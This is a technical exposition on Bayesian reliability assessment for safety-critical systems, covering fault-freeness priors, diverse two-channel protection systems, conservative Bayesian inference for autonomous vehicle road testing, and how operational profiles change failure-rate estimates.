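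Suppose a system has handled k demands without failure and its operator wants to know the chance that it will handle k more. With probability q its pfd is zero. Otherwise it has some pfd p, and z = (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that such a faulty system gets through k demands. Its chance of getting through 2k demands is z². Dividing the overall chance of surviving 2k demands by the chance of surviving the first k gives

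P(k more clean demands, given k) = [q + (1 − q)z²] / [q + (1 − q)z].

The assessor does not know z and so takes the value that makes this expression smallest. If z were 0, a faulty system would already have failed, and if z were 1, a faulty system would practically never fail. The expression equals 1 in both cases, so its minimum lies in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 − q)z² + 2qz − q = 0, so z = √q/(1 + √q).

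At the minimum, the expression equals the derivative of its numerator divided by the derivative of its denominator, which is 2z. The worst-case chance of k more clean demands is therefore

2√q/(1 + √q).

For q = 0.5 this is 83%, and for q = 0.1 it is 48%.

The calculation gave the faulty system a single pfd, but Strigini and Povyakalo prove that spreading the belief over many values cannot make the answer worse. If z is the average chance of surviving k demands, spreading the belief with z fixed leaves the denominator unchanged. It cannot lower the numerator, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average.

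The worst case is a fault just rare enough for the test to have missed it. For q = 0.5, its pfd is about 0.88/k, so after the 4,602 clean demands in the reactor example, it would cause a failure about once in 5,200 demands. A much more frequent fault would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a much rarer one would probably not cause any in the next 4,602 demands.

The same method works for shorter and longer future periods. The table gives the worst-case chance of no failure in each period after a long record of k demands without failure, with the result from the uniform prior for comparison.

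| Prior belief | Next k/10 demands | Next k demands | Next 10k demands | Any number of demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 90% | 48% | 16% | 10% |
| q = 0.5 | 97% | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| q = 0.9 | 99.6% | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| Uniform prior, no fault-freeness | 91% | 50% | 9% | 0% |

Protection systems can benefit most, because one that will face 100 demands in its lifetime can easily go through 1,000 in testing. For a system that must last far longer than its test, the answer is hardly better than q.

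Strigini and Povyakalo warn against assuming a uniform prior for the probability of failure of a faulty system unless there is evidence for it. If the prior probability that the system has no faults is q = 0.5 and it completes 1,000 demands without failing, the uniform prior gives a 0.05% chance of a failure in the next 1,000. The worst-case prior with the same q gives 17%, more than 300 times as high.

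A fault-free system cannot fail, so a single failure reduces the posterior probability of fault-freeness to zero. If the assessor has no other justified belief about how often a faulty system could fail, the worst-case probability of future success also drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo see this fragility as an advantage. When a product that people thought almost immune to design faults fails, its owners normally take it out of service and look for the cause. If they repair it, the repaired version is a new product and needs a new prior. To keep it unchanged, they have to show that the failure had another cause or that the fault causes failures rarely enough to be acceptable.

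### Whether a neural network could be fault-free

A fault-free perception network would make no dangerous mistakes on any image it could receive in use. Zhao and colleagues divide a network's error into three parts. The *Bayes error* is the share of mistakes that even the best possible classifier would make, because the image does not determine the answer and people might label it differently. The *approximation error* comes from the limits of the chosen network design, and the *estimation error* comes from training that did not find the best network of that design. They suggest that an assessor could have some confidence that the approximation and estimation errors are both zero, much as one can have some confidence that a conventional program has no faults.

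This is a weak basis for a prior. The research cited to support it is about finding globally optimal networks, but a network with the lowest possible error on its training examples can still be wrong about new images. Even a perfectly trained network would still have the Bayes error. If that were one in a million, the network would have only a 37% chance of classifying a million images without a mistake, so fault-freeness would lose its main benefit, a guarantee for any length of service.

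A non-zero q is easier to defend for a small network with a complete specification. For example, a network might read a temperature and a pressure and decide whether to shut down a reactor, with a written rule that gives the right answer for every pair of readings. A verifier could check the network against the rule over the whole range of readings, and the remaining doubt would concern the rule and the verifier, as it does for ordinary software. Engineers who can write such a rule usually have little need to train a network, though a network may run faster or use less memory.

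Assessors can also relax the idea of perfection. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, use the term "quasi-perfect" for a system whose pfd is so small that it makes no practical difference. Strigini and Povyakalo likewise allow the favourable part of the prior to be placed at a pfd slightly above zero, since even a long and closely examined record cannot show that the pfd is exactly zero. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁸ has a 99% chance of surviving a million demands. Relaxing the assumption helps with simple conventional software, where proof and a long record can support belief in such a low pfd. For a neural network that processes camera images in city traffic, an assessor would need some other reason for that belief, and success on a test set of a few million images would not be enough.

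### A simple backup for a complex system

Fault-freeness is also useful when a system has a backup. At Sizewell B, the software-based primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for a believable claim that it contains no faults. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor. As with separately written versions of a program, multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities would be wrong. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that assessors can instead multiply the pfd of the complex channel by the probability that the simple channel has any relevant fault.

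Call the complex channel A, with pfd p_A, and the simple channel B, with probability p_B of being faulty. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, which cannot happen if B is fault-free. If B is faulty, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, namely that it fails on every demand on which A fails. Therefore

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails and B is faulty) = p_A × p_B.

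With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the system's pfd is at most 10⁻⁵.

The last step requires A's failure on a given demand to be independent of whether B is faulty. Littlewood and Rushby argue that this holds once p_A and p_B are known. A fault in B is present on every demand, so learning of it does not make the next demand more likely to be hard for A. The argument does not extend to the failures of two channels that both merely fail rarely, because a hard demand makes both channels more likely to fail.

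In practice the assessor has only beliefs about p_A and p_B, and can multiply their means only if those beliefs are independent too. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the developers understood the safety requirements. If they did, A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty. If they did not, A fails once in 10 demands and B is certainly faulty. The mean of p_A is then about 1.1 × 10⁻³ and the mean of p_B about 1.1 × 10⁻², which multiply to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The correct bound is the mean of the product, about 10⁻³, which is some 80 times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the developers misunderstood the requirements.

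Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C for causes that would defeat both channels at once. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the mean values if there is no such common cause. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, in line with a limit that UK nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. With P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵. A worked example in *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* uses 10⁻³ for P_B, and the result is still 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Once the product is smaller than C, further work on either channel achieves little.

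An incident in 2005 shows what C has to cover. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, despite plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The computer in charge of moving fuel could not send its commands. A separate device measured the fuel level, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to a mistaken idea of how to tell whether a fuel computer was healthy.

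An assessor who does not want to choose a value for C can allow for any dependence between the two beliefs, but the resulting bound can be much weaker. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, consider an assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that p_B is below 10⁻². The bound on the mean system pfd is about 0.05, because the two 5% doubts might coincide and the system might then be certain to fail. If the assessor is also certain that p_A is never above 10⁻³ and p_B never above 0.1, the bound falls to 10⁻⁵ or less. Confidence statements are easier to combine, because the upper bounds on p_A and p_B multiply and the doubts add. An assessor with 95% confidence that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confidence that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸.

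The result helps little when the simple channel relies on learned perception. Suppose a car's emergency brake uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. The network will almost certainly miss some pedestrian in some conditions, so p_B is close to 1 and the product is almost equal to p_A. The brake may well prevent many crashes, but the product does not reflect this. Replacing p_B with the network's pfd would be invalid, because fog or low sun can make the main system and the backup fail on the same demand. Zhao and colleagues mention designs in which a smaller network, simple enough to verify formally, takes over when the main one is unsure. Verification would support a low p_B only if it covered every dangerous mistake the smaller network could make in use.

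Even a backup without learning has to interpret the world correctly. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, on which a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible and therefore as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. How well such a rule matches reality varies from one demand to the next, so Littlewood and Rushby hold that engineers must measure the match as a reliability and cannot claim that it is fault-free. A car that brakes whenever its radar reports an object within stopping distance could have fault-free logic, but the assessor would still need a separate figure for how often the radar misses objects. If the main driving system uses the same radar, those misses are a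 common cause of failure in both systems.

### Whether the prior assumes the conclusion

A critic can object that all this assumes what it is meant to prove. An assessor who starts with q = 0.9 already believes the system is probably safe forever, and the calculation produces much the same belief, expressed as a number. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect reject probabilities for design faults altogether, as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion.

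As the objection says, the answer depends heavily on q, especially for long lifetimes. But the argument is circular only if nothing independent supports the prior. A value of q based on proofs, inspections and the record of earlier products adds information that the test results do not contain. An assessor assumes the conclusion by choosing q to produce the required answer, or by using the same failure-free tests both to justify the prior and to update it.

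A regulator who approves a system after 4,603 failure-free demands without stating a prior still has to assume that bad systems seldom reach the test, as the example of the supplier with a poor history showed. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about practitioners who reject probabilities but want better assurance methods. Calling one method better than another means that systems approved under it will have fewer accidents, which is a claim about probability.

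The prior can also be tested. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed checking by experiment the theory that leads from confidence in fault-freeness to a prediction of failure-free operation. Suppose assessors gave each of 20 unrelated products a probability q = 0.9 of being fault-free. If they were right, at most about two products should ever show a relevant failure, and the chance of six or more doing so would be only about 1%. Six failed products would be good evidence that the assessors had been overconfident. A lack of failures would be weaker evidence in their favour, because some faulty products may not have failed yet.

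Such checks need records that few organisations have. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that general evidence about how well development methods work is not widely available, and they expect their approach to be useful first to companies that collect their own data. Records are harder to build up for driving software because developers often replace a release before it has driven far enough to show whether their initial confidence in it was justified.

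## Conservative Bayesian inference: the worst prior the evidence allows

Few assessors can justify a complete prior. An assessor might defend 90% confidence that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.001, but a complete prior also specifies details for which nobody has evidence, such as the probability that the pfd lies between 0.0003 and 0.0004. When a test produces no failures, these details can change the amount of testing required tenfold.

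*Conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI) lets the assessor leave those details out. The assessor states the few prior beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior that agrees with them, updates each with the test results, and reports the least favourable answer. There are infinitely many such priors, so the method relies on theorems that identify the worst one. If the stated beliefs are sound and the model of failures holds, the assessor's confidence is at least the reported figure, whatever the rest of the prior looks like.

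### A single belief about a reactor's software

The method goes back to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, who started from a problem in the licensing of Sizewell B. The reactor's protection software was originally required to have a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or better. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence, and a review of the whole plant's safety case showed that 10⁻³ was adequate. At one stage people seemed to argue that because they were reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴, they could safely treat 10⁻³ as the true figure. Bishop and colleagues asked whether such an argument is ever valid.

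Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the pfd is at most y, and will say nothing more. The chance of failure on the next demand is the mean of their prior. The mean is highest when all the favourable probability sits at y and all the doubt, x, sits at 1, which represents a system that always fails. The worst-case chance of failure is therefore

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

This can never be smaller than x. With y = 10⁻⁴, the assessor needs 99.91% confidence to treat 10⁻³ as the pfd. Bishop and colleagues concede that this is too conservative to be useful without test results.

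Passing even a short test greatly lowers the worst-case chance of failure, because a system that always fails could not have passed. The worst-case prior now places the doubt at a lower pfd, high enough to do harm but low enough that the system could plausibly have passed the test. The table gives the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand when the stated belief is that the pfd is at most 0.0005.

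| Clean demands | 90% prior confidence | 95% prior confidence | 99% prior confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.0023 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00088 | 0.00057 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00069 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 |

The figures approach 0.0005 but would not fall below it even after a billion demands without a failure. The assessor has not said how far below 0.0005 the pfd might be, so the worst prior puts all the favourable probability at exactly 0.0005. Bishop and colleagues expect that a real expert would find this too conservative after seeing such a long record.

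The expert could add a second belief, about a much smaller pfd, but people judge such extreme probabilities badly. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable giving some probability that the system is fault-free. If the expert with 99% confidence also gives this a 50% probability, the worst-case figure after 1,000 clean demands drops to 0.00019.

### Why the worst prior has two points

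Early versions of CBI covered only tests without failures. That suits a reactor's protection system, but a large fleet of cars will have crashes. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to records with failures, and the 2020 vehicle study by Zhao and colleagues developed it further. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applied it to a car that moves to different driving conditions.

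The assessor states two beliefs about the car's probability of failure per mile (pfm). They have confidence θ that the pfm is at most ε, the engineers' target. They are also certain that the pfm is no lower than some floor, because tyres and engines would sometimes fail even if the software were perfect. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at 10⁻¹⁵. The assessor wants to know how confident they can be that the pfm is at most p, a looser bound than ε.

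The theorem is that the worst prior puts probability θ on one value, somewhere between the floor and ε, and the remaining 1 − θ on one value at or just above p. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the pfm is at most p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The worst prior is the one an opponent would choose to make the confidence as low as possible while respecting the stated beliefs. Those beliefs fix the total probability above ε at 1 − θ, but not how it is spread. Probability between ε and p would support the claim, so the opponent moves it all above p. They place it as close to p as possible, because a clean record is more likely at lower failure rates. They place the remaining probability, θ, at ε, because that is where a clean record is least likely among the values that meet the goal. The record then has to distinguish a car that only just meets its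 goal from one that only just fails the claim.

When p is small, the odds in favour of the claim start at θ/(1 − θ) and grow by a factor of about e^(n(p − ε)). Reaching confidence c therefore takes about

n = [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (p − ε)

miles without a failure.

### 69 million miles or 476 million

In Zhao and colleagues' main example, the failure is a death and the claim is that the car is no worse than human drivers were in 2013, so p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The engineers aimed for a car a hundred times safer, so ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. For 95% confidence, the assessor needs 69 million miles without a death if θ = 0.9, a quarter of the 275 million in the RAND study, and 476 million if θ = 0.1. The same formula gives the other distances in this table.

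| Prior confidence θ that the car meets its goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million |
| 0.8 | 144 million |
| 0.9 | 69 million |
| 0.94 | 18 million |
| 0.95 | none |

This test needs fewer miles than the RAND test because it relies on the prior. The worst prior for θ = 0.9 can be pictured as 1,000 car designs, of which 900 exactly meet the goal and 100 are very slightly worse than human drivers. About 893 of the 900 would drive 69 million miles without a death, and so would about 47 of the 100. The good designs therefore make up 95% of those that pass, as required. But a bad design would pass this test almost half the time, compared with only 5% for the RAND test, so the 69 million miles give little reassurance to someone who doubts the 90%.

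The strictness of the goal matters much less than θ. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles. Relaxing the goal to ten times safer raises the requirement to 76 million miles, while keeping the hundredfold goal with only 80% confidence doubles it. Strong evidence for a modest goal is therefore more useful for showing that a car matches human drivers than weaker evidence for an ambitious goal.

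A modest goal limits what the assessor can claim later. As the claimed bound p falls towards the goal ε, the required distance grows without limit. With θ = 0.9, CBI requires more miles than the classical test whenever p is less than about a third above ε. For any bound tighter than ε, the guaranteed confidence is zero and no amount of testing can raise it, since all of θ might lie between that bound and ε. Even if the car in the example drove a trillion miles without a death, the assessor could not claim that it is 200 times safer than human drivers, although a classical test would support that claim after about 55 billion miles. To use the extra miles, the assessor would need a justified belief about some bound below ε.

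The method is more practical for less demanding targets. Zhao and colleagues give the example of industrial or agricultural vehicles that work in restricted areas, with a goal of 10⁻⁴ failures per mile and a claim of 10⁻³. With θ = 0.9, the formula requires about 830 miles without a failure, compared with about 3,000 for the classical test.

### After a death

After a death, the worst prior places the favourable probability at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵ instead of at ε. A death is almost impossible for a car at the floor, so it counts far more heavily against such a car than against one at ε. Zhao and colleagues compare the resulting requirements with those of other methods, all at 95% confidence.

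| Method | Claim of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹, after 43 deaths | Claim of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹, after one death |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, as in the RAND study | 4.97 billion miles | 243 million miles |
| Uniform prior | 6.40 billion | 1.15 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 6.33 billion | 948 million |
| CBI with θ = 0.9 | 78.9 billion | 3.88 billion |

The classical row is not quite comparable with the others because it is for a weaker claim. RAND's method gives the distance needed to show that a car with the stated death rate is better than the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A classical test of the claims in the column headings would need about as many miles as the uniform prior does.

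Zhao and colleagues argue that the much larger CBI figures serve public safety because they avoid optimistic assumptions hidden in the smooth priors. Yet a car with 43 deaths in 78.9 billion miles has an observed death rate a sixteenth of the bound. The worst prior allows only two kinds of car, and neither fits this record. A car just above the bound would have had about 690 deaths over that distance, and a car at the floor would have had less than a one in ten thousand chance of even one. Hardly any assessor would hold such a prior, but it remains in the calculation because the stated beliefs do not exclude it.

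These figures also depend heavily on the floor, which made no difference when there were no deaths. Raising the floor from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² would cut the distance required after one death from 3.88 billion miles to about 2.2 billion. With a floor of zero, no distance would be enough. An assessor who expects some deaths therefore needs good evidence for the floor they choose.

A company might attribute a death to bad luck and ask to keep testing the unchanged car. Zhao and colleagues derive how many more miles the car would have to drive without a death to restore the claim that its record supported before. For θ = 0.9 and 95% confidence, their formula gives the following distances.

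| Clean miles before the death | Death rate that they supported, relative to human drivers | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 69 million | the same | 1.5 billion |
| 760 million | one tenth | 12.7 billion |
| 21 billion | about 1/75 | 66 billion |
| growing without limit | approaching 1/100 | approaching 9.2 billion |

A longer clean record supports a stronger claim, so at first the driving needed to offset a death increases with the length of the record. For much longer records, the extra driving needed falls, because a car that exactly meets its goal would have had several deaths over such a distance, and a single death counts less strongly against the favourable part of the prior. The final figure is 1/ε, the average distance between deaths for such a car.

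### When the stated beliefs are too coarse

In 2025 Salako and Muhammad studied a different claim, that a system will handle its next m demands without failure. The figures of 46,861 failure-free demands for the worst prior and 4,602 for the uniform prior come from this work. Both priors give a 99.99% probability to a pfd above 10⁻⁴, but the worst prior concentrates that probability at a pfd of about 1 in 4,200. A system with that pfd would handle 46,861 demands without failure only about once in 70,000 attempts, but the prior makes it so likely to begin with that it remains the most probable explanation of the failure-free record.

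The comparison is a poor guide to how much testing a good system needs, because an assessor with favourable evidence from design and verification would start with much more confidence in a low pfd.

The relative gap narrows when failures occur but does not close. After one failure, the same claim requires 9,229 demands in total under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the worst prior. After nine failures, it requires 46,239 and 245,460.

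As with fault-freeness, a single failure can make the claim permanently impossible to establish if the stated beliefs are too coarse. Suppose an assessor gives only the probabilities that the pfd is below and above 10⁻⁴, and the system then fails once in a million demands. The worst prior assigns the first probability to a pfd of exactly zero, which the failure rules out. The rest of the probability can lie arbitrarily close to a pfd of 1, so the guaranteed chance of future success is zero.

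To avoid this, the assessor needs at least three ranges, so that one covers pfds that are small but not negligible. The upper end of that middle range, y₂, also has to be low enough, because once a failure has occurred, the guaranteed chance of surviving m demands cannot exceed (1 − y₂)^m. For 99% confidence over 46 demands, y₂ must be below about 2.2 in 10,000.

After 999,999 successes in a million demands, conservative Bayesian inference can still give a system zero probability of handling the next one. Salako and Muhammad call objections to this result misguided, since it correctly shows which unfavourable conclusions the stated beliefs leave open. Their logic is right, but no sensible assessor thinks that such a system will certainly fail, so an assessor who gets zero knew more than they stated. Assessors should state that knowledge before testing, because someone who adds a missing belief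 after a failure can choose one that rescues the product.

### Conservative for which claim, data and model

No prior is the worst for every purpose. Suppose an assessor gives a 50% probability to a pfd of at most 10⁻⁴ and then sees 2,000 clean demands. For the worst-case confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻³, the other 50% belongs just above 10⁻³, and the result is 86%. For the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand, it belongs at about 7.4 × 10⁻⁴, where it raises that chance most. Reusing this second prior to calculate confidence in 10⁻³ would give 100%, because all its probability lies below 10⁻³. Zhao and colleagues warn that such misuse always errs towards optimism. Any other prior gives a result at least as favourable as the worst prior for the claim in question.

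The confidence an assessor can claim also depends on how much detail the data record. In their 2026 study of a car's safety monitor, Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who is 90% confident that the monitor meets its accuracy target and who knows that its total error rate cannot be below some tiny floor. The monitor makes one error after a long clean run. If the log records only that an error occurred, enough further clean operation restores the assessor's confidence. If the log also records that the error was a false alarm, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero and stays there. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs allow for an accurate monitor that sometimes misses dangers but never gives false alarms. The worst prior puts all the favourable probability on such a monitor, which the false alarm rules out.

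In this example, an assessor who ignores the type of error and takes the worst case over what is left ends up more confident than if they used the full log, though they may think they are being cautious. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who uses the full log can still recover from the error if they can justify a separate floor for each type of error.

The statistical model can also mislead, and taking the worst case over priors protects only against errors in the prior. Every calculation so far has assumed independent trials with a constant failure probability. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from that assumption changed the conservative results considerably.

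### Robust Bayesian analysis and imprecise probability

Statisticians had studied sets of priors long before CBI. In *robust Bayesian analysis*, they calculate the lowest and highest posterior results that a set of priors allows, and treat the gap as a measure of how much the choice of prior matters. After 69 million clean miles, confidence in the car from the main example is between 95% and 100% if θ = 0.9, and between 19% and 100% if θ = 0.1. By this measure, the conclusion is fairly stable for θ = 0.9 and highly sensitive to the choice of prior for θ = 0.1.

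A conservative assessor uses only the lower figure and asks whether it is good enough, so the two approaches can lead to different verdicts on the same set of priors. If the results ranged from 30% to 35%, a robust analyst would conclude that the prior hardly mattered, while an assessor who needed 95% would reject the claim. Salako and Muhammad relate CBI to a rule from decision theory called conditional Γ-maximin. Under this rule, a decision-maker finds each action's worst expected result over a set of priors, given the data, and chooses the action for which that result is best. In CBI, the two actions are accepting and rejecting the system.

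*Imprecise probability* goes further and represents beliefs as ranges. An assessor in the vehicle example has to give θ a single value, even though the rest of the prior stays open. With imprecise probabilities, they could say that θ lies between 0.8 and 0.95. Salako and Muhammad suggest adding such ranges to CBI. This would be easy in the single-car theorem, because a higher θ always increases the confidence after a clean record. The assessor would use the lowest value, 0.8, and require 144 million miles.

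### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, notes that when a conservative estimate misses the target, the assessor cannot tell whether the system is inadequate or the estimate is too conservative. The record of 43 deaths in 78.9 billion miles shows how severe this problem can be. A regulator who treated the conservative figure as a best estimate could keep a very safe car off the road and leave people relying on more dangerous drivers.

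Zhao and colleagues reply that conservatism need not lead to very pessimistic results, since CBI requires 69 million miles in their example and the classical test requires 275 million. That comparison does not fairly measure pessimism, because the CBI figure includes a 90% prior belief that the classical test does not use. Their stronger reply is that when CBI fails to support a claim, developers can see which belief is missing and direct design and verification towards providing evidence for it. Each further justified belief shrinks the set of allowed priors. Salako and Muhammad show that as the stated ranges become narrower and more numerous, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a complete prior.

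Another complaint is that the worst prior can depend on the test results, as when a death moves the favourable probability from ε to the floor. A prior should describe what the assessor believed before the test, and nobody could have chosen this one in advance. Salako and Muhammad answer that the worst prior represents what somebody with the same evidence could have believed, not what the assessor did believe, and that such a person's doubts after the test would be justified. This is a reasonable basis for a guarantee, as long as nobody presents the result as the assessor's own opinion.

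### Where θ comes from

CBI still needs subjective judgement about the prior, but only for a few numbers. Salako and Muhammad accept that evidence about a system's development and testing does not determine a single correct prior confidence. They recommend formal methods for eliciting expert judgement, like those in NUREG-1150, a US study of nuclear reactor risks. These methods let others inspect the reasoning and reduce known biases. If experts can defend noticeably different values, the assessor should repeat the calculation with each one.

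For the car, that check is not reassuring. Experts who looked at the same evidence could easily disagree about whether θ should be 0.8 or 0.95, and the requirement falls from 144 million miles at 0.8 to none at 0.95. CBI protects against unjustified assumptions about the shape of the prior, but not against an inflated θ.

Zhao and colleagues defend stating θ by noting that a company needs a good deal of confidence in a car before testing it on public roads. Writing the figure down gives a regulator something specific to challenge.

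The evidence behind θ is especially important for software that changes often. A Waymo release might drive 40 million miles in ten weeks. If nobody died in those miles, an assessor who started with θ = 0.9 would end with at least 93% confidence that the release was no worse than human drivers. An assessor who started with θ = 0.5 would end with at least 61% confidence.

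## Assumptions about conditions of use and independence between trials

The 93% and 61% confidence figures for a Waymo release are a guide to its future driving only if the miles in the record resemble the miles the cars will drive later and the outcome of one mile does not affect the next. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) depends on both assumptions as much as any other method does.

### One car, several failure rates

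A car's probability of failure per mile (pfm) is an average over the conditions it drives in. If a share wᵢ of its miles falls in condition i, and pᵢ is the probability of failure on a mile there, then

pfm = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

The shares make up the operational profile, so they can change while the car stays the same.

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, uses an invented example with five driving conditions and accident rates far higher than those of real cars. He gives the accident rate in each condition a Beta prior and compares three profiles. The expected pfm in the last row follows from his figures.

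| Condition | Prior for accident rate | Mean per 1,000 miles | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(2, 299) | 6.6 | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | Beta(2, 800) | 2.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | Beta(2, 1500) | 1.3 | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | Beta(2, 1000) | 2.0 | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | Beta(1, 400) | 2.5 | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Expected accidents per 1,000 miles | | | 2.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

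Profiles 1 and 2 differ only in that conditions 1 and 3 swap shares, but the expected number of accidents is nearly 70% higher under profile 2.

Cars in a single fleet can differ in the same way. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, follows five identical cars that each drive 100 miles without an accident. One car drives 7 of its miles in condition 1, and another drives 45. If the cars pool their data on accident rates but each estimates its own profile, the expected pfm is about 1.9 per 1,000 miles for the first car and 2.6 for the second. The fleet as a whole can therefore meet a safety target that some of its cars miss.

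A developer can meet an average target by improving safety in the most common conditions and neglecting rare ones. Setting a separate target for each condition would prevent this, but showing that a car meets them all would take far more driving. To show that it matches the human death rate in each of five conditions, a car would need to drive RAND's 275 million miles without a death in each, or about 1.4 billion miles in total.

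Testers who know the profile do not have to reproduce it in their tests. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses the opposite mix and measures 86%. Both get 90.7% if they weight their results for each animal by the proportions in Germany, about four cats to three dogs. A car company can likewise test difficult conditions more often than they arise in use and correct for this afterwards, as long as it knows how often they arise.

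### Five hundred clean miles and a worse forecast

Popov uses the weighted sum to criticise the usual calculation, which he calls *black-box* because it keeps only the total miles and total accidents. His *white-box* calculation keeps separate totals for each condition and also treats the profile as uncertain. Its prior for the profile is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to several shares that add up to 1. The parameters, which act like miles counted before testing began, are 10, 10, 40, 30 and 10, so condition 1 has an expected share of 10%.

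The five cars then drive 500 miles in total without an accident. The white-box calculation adds the miles in each condition to the matching Dirichlet parameter and to the second parameter of that condition's Beta prior.

| Condition | Clean miles | Expected share, before → after | Accidents per 1,000 miles, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 10% → 22.8% | 6.6 → 4.7 |
| 2 | 123 | 10% → 22.2% | 2.5 → 2.2 |
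| 3 | 109 | 40% → 24.8% | 1.3 → 1.2 |
| 4 | 76 | 30% → 17.7% | 2.0 → 1.9 |
| 5 | 65 | 10% → 12.5% | 2.5 → 2.1 |
| All | 500 | | 2.3 → 2.5 |

The estimated accident rate falls in every condition, yet the expected pfm rises from about 0.0023 to 0.0025 because the expected share of condition 1, the most dangerous, has more than doubled. The new shares alone would have raised the expected pfm to 0.0031, and the accident-free miles lower it only to 0.0025. If the assessor keeps the original shares, the same miles lower the expected pfm to 0.0020.

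A black-box update also gives roughly 0.0020 if a Beta distribution with the same mean and variance replaces Popov's prior. Nearly all the difference between the two methods' results in this example therefore comes from updating the profile, and little comes from keeping separate accident records for each condition.

The rise is correct if the 500 miles are a fair sample of future use. That is plausible for a robotaxi fleet that goes where riders ask, in a city where it will keep operating, but not for a test programme whose engineers choose the routes. If the engineers sent the cars into condition 1 because it was dangerous, the miles driven there don't show how often customers will meet it.

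Treating test miles as a sample of use can also make a car look safer than it is. Suppose the fleet drove all 500 failure-free miles in condition 3, the safest. The white-box calculation would almost halve the expected pfm, to 0.0012. With the original shares, it would fall only to 0.0022. Popov warns that easy miles do not show that a car is ready for public roads, but his rule for updating the profile lowers the expected pfm after such miles even more than the black-box method does.

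The result also depends on how firmly the assessor believed in the original profile. Popov's Dirichlet parameters add up to only 100, so 500 test miles outweigh them five to one. Making the parameters a hundred times larger would leave the starting shares the same but lower the expected pfm to 0.0020. The rule treats 500 miles as 500 independent draws from the profile, although a car that enters heavy traffic usually stays in it for a while.

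A safer approach is to estimate the profile from trip requests, traffic counts and weather records, and to use test miles only for the accident rates. Popov's method allows this because it updates the profile and the rates separately. His scheme for individual cars already estimates the two from different data.

### Whether the comparison refutes the conservative method

Popov also argues that CBI is not truly conservative. He reports the following confidence, after the 500 clean miles, that the pfm is at most 0.003.

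| Method | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Prior, before the 500 miles | 82.1% |
| White-box | 76.3% |
| Black-box with a complete prior | 91.2% |
| CBI, as Popov calculates it | 92.6% |
| CBI, with the prior belief placed at 0.003 | 82.1% |

CBI cannot give more confidence than a black-box calculation whose prior satisfies the same stated beliefs. Popov gets 92.6% by taking the 82.1% prior confidence that the pfm is at most 0.003 and placing all of it at 0.001. The worst-case prior would place it at 0.003, and the failure-free miles would then add no confidence.

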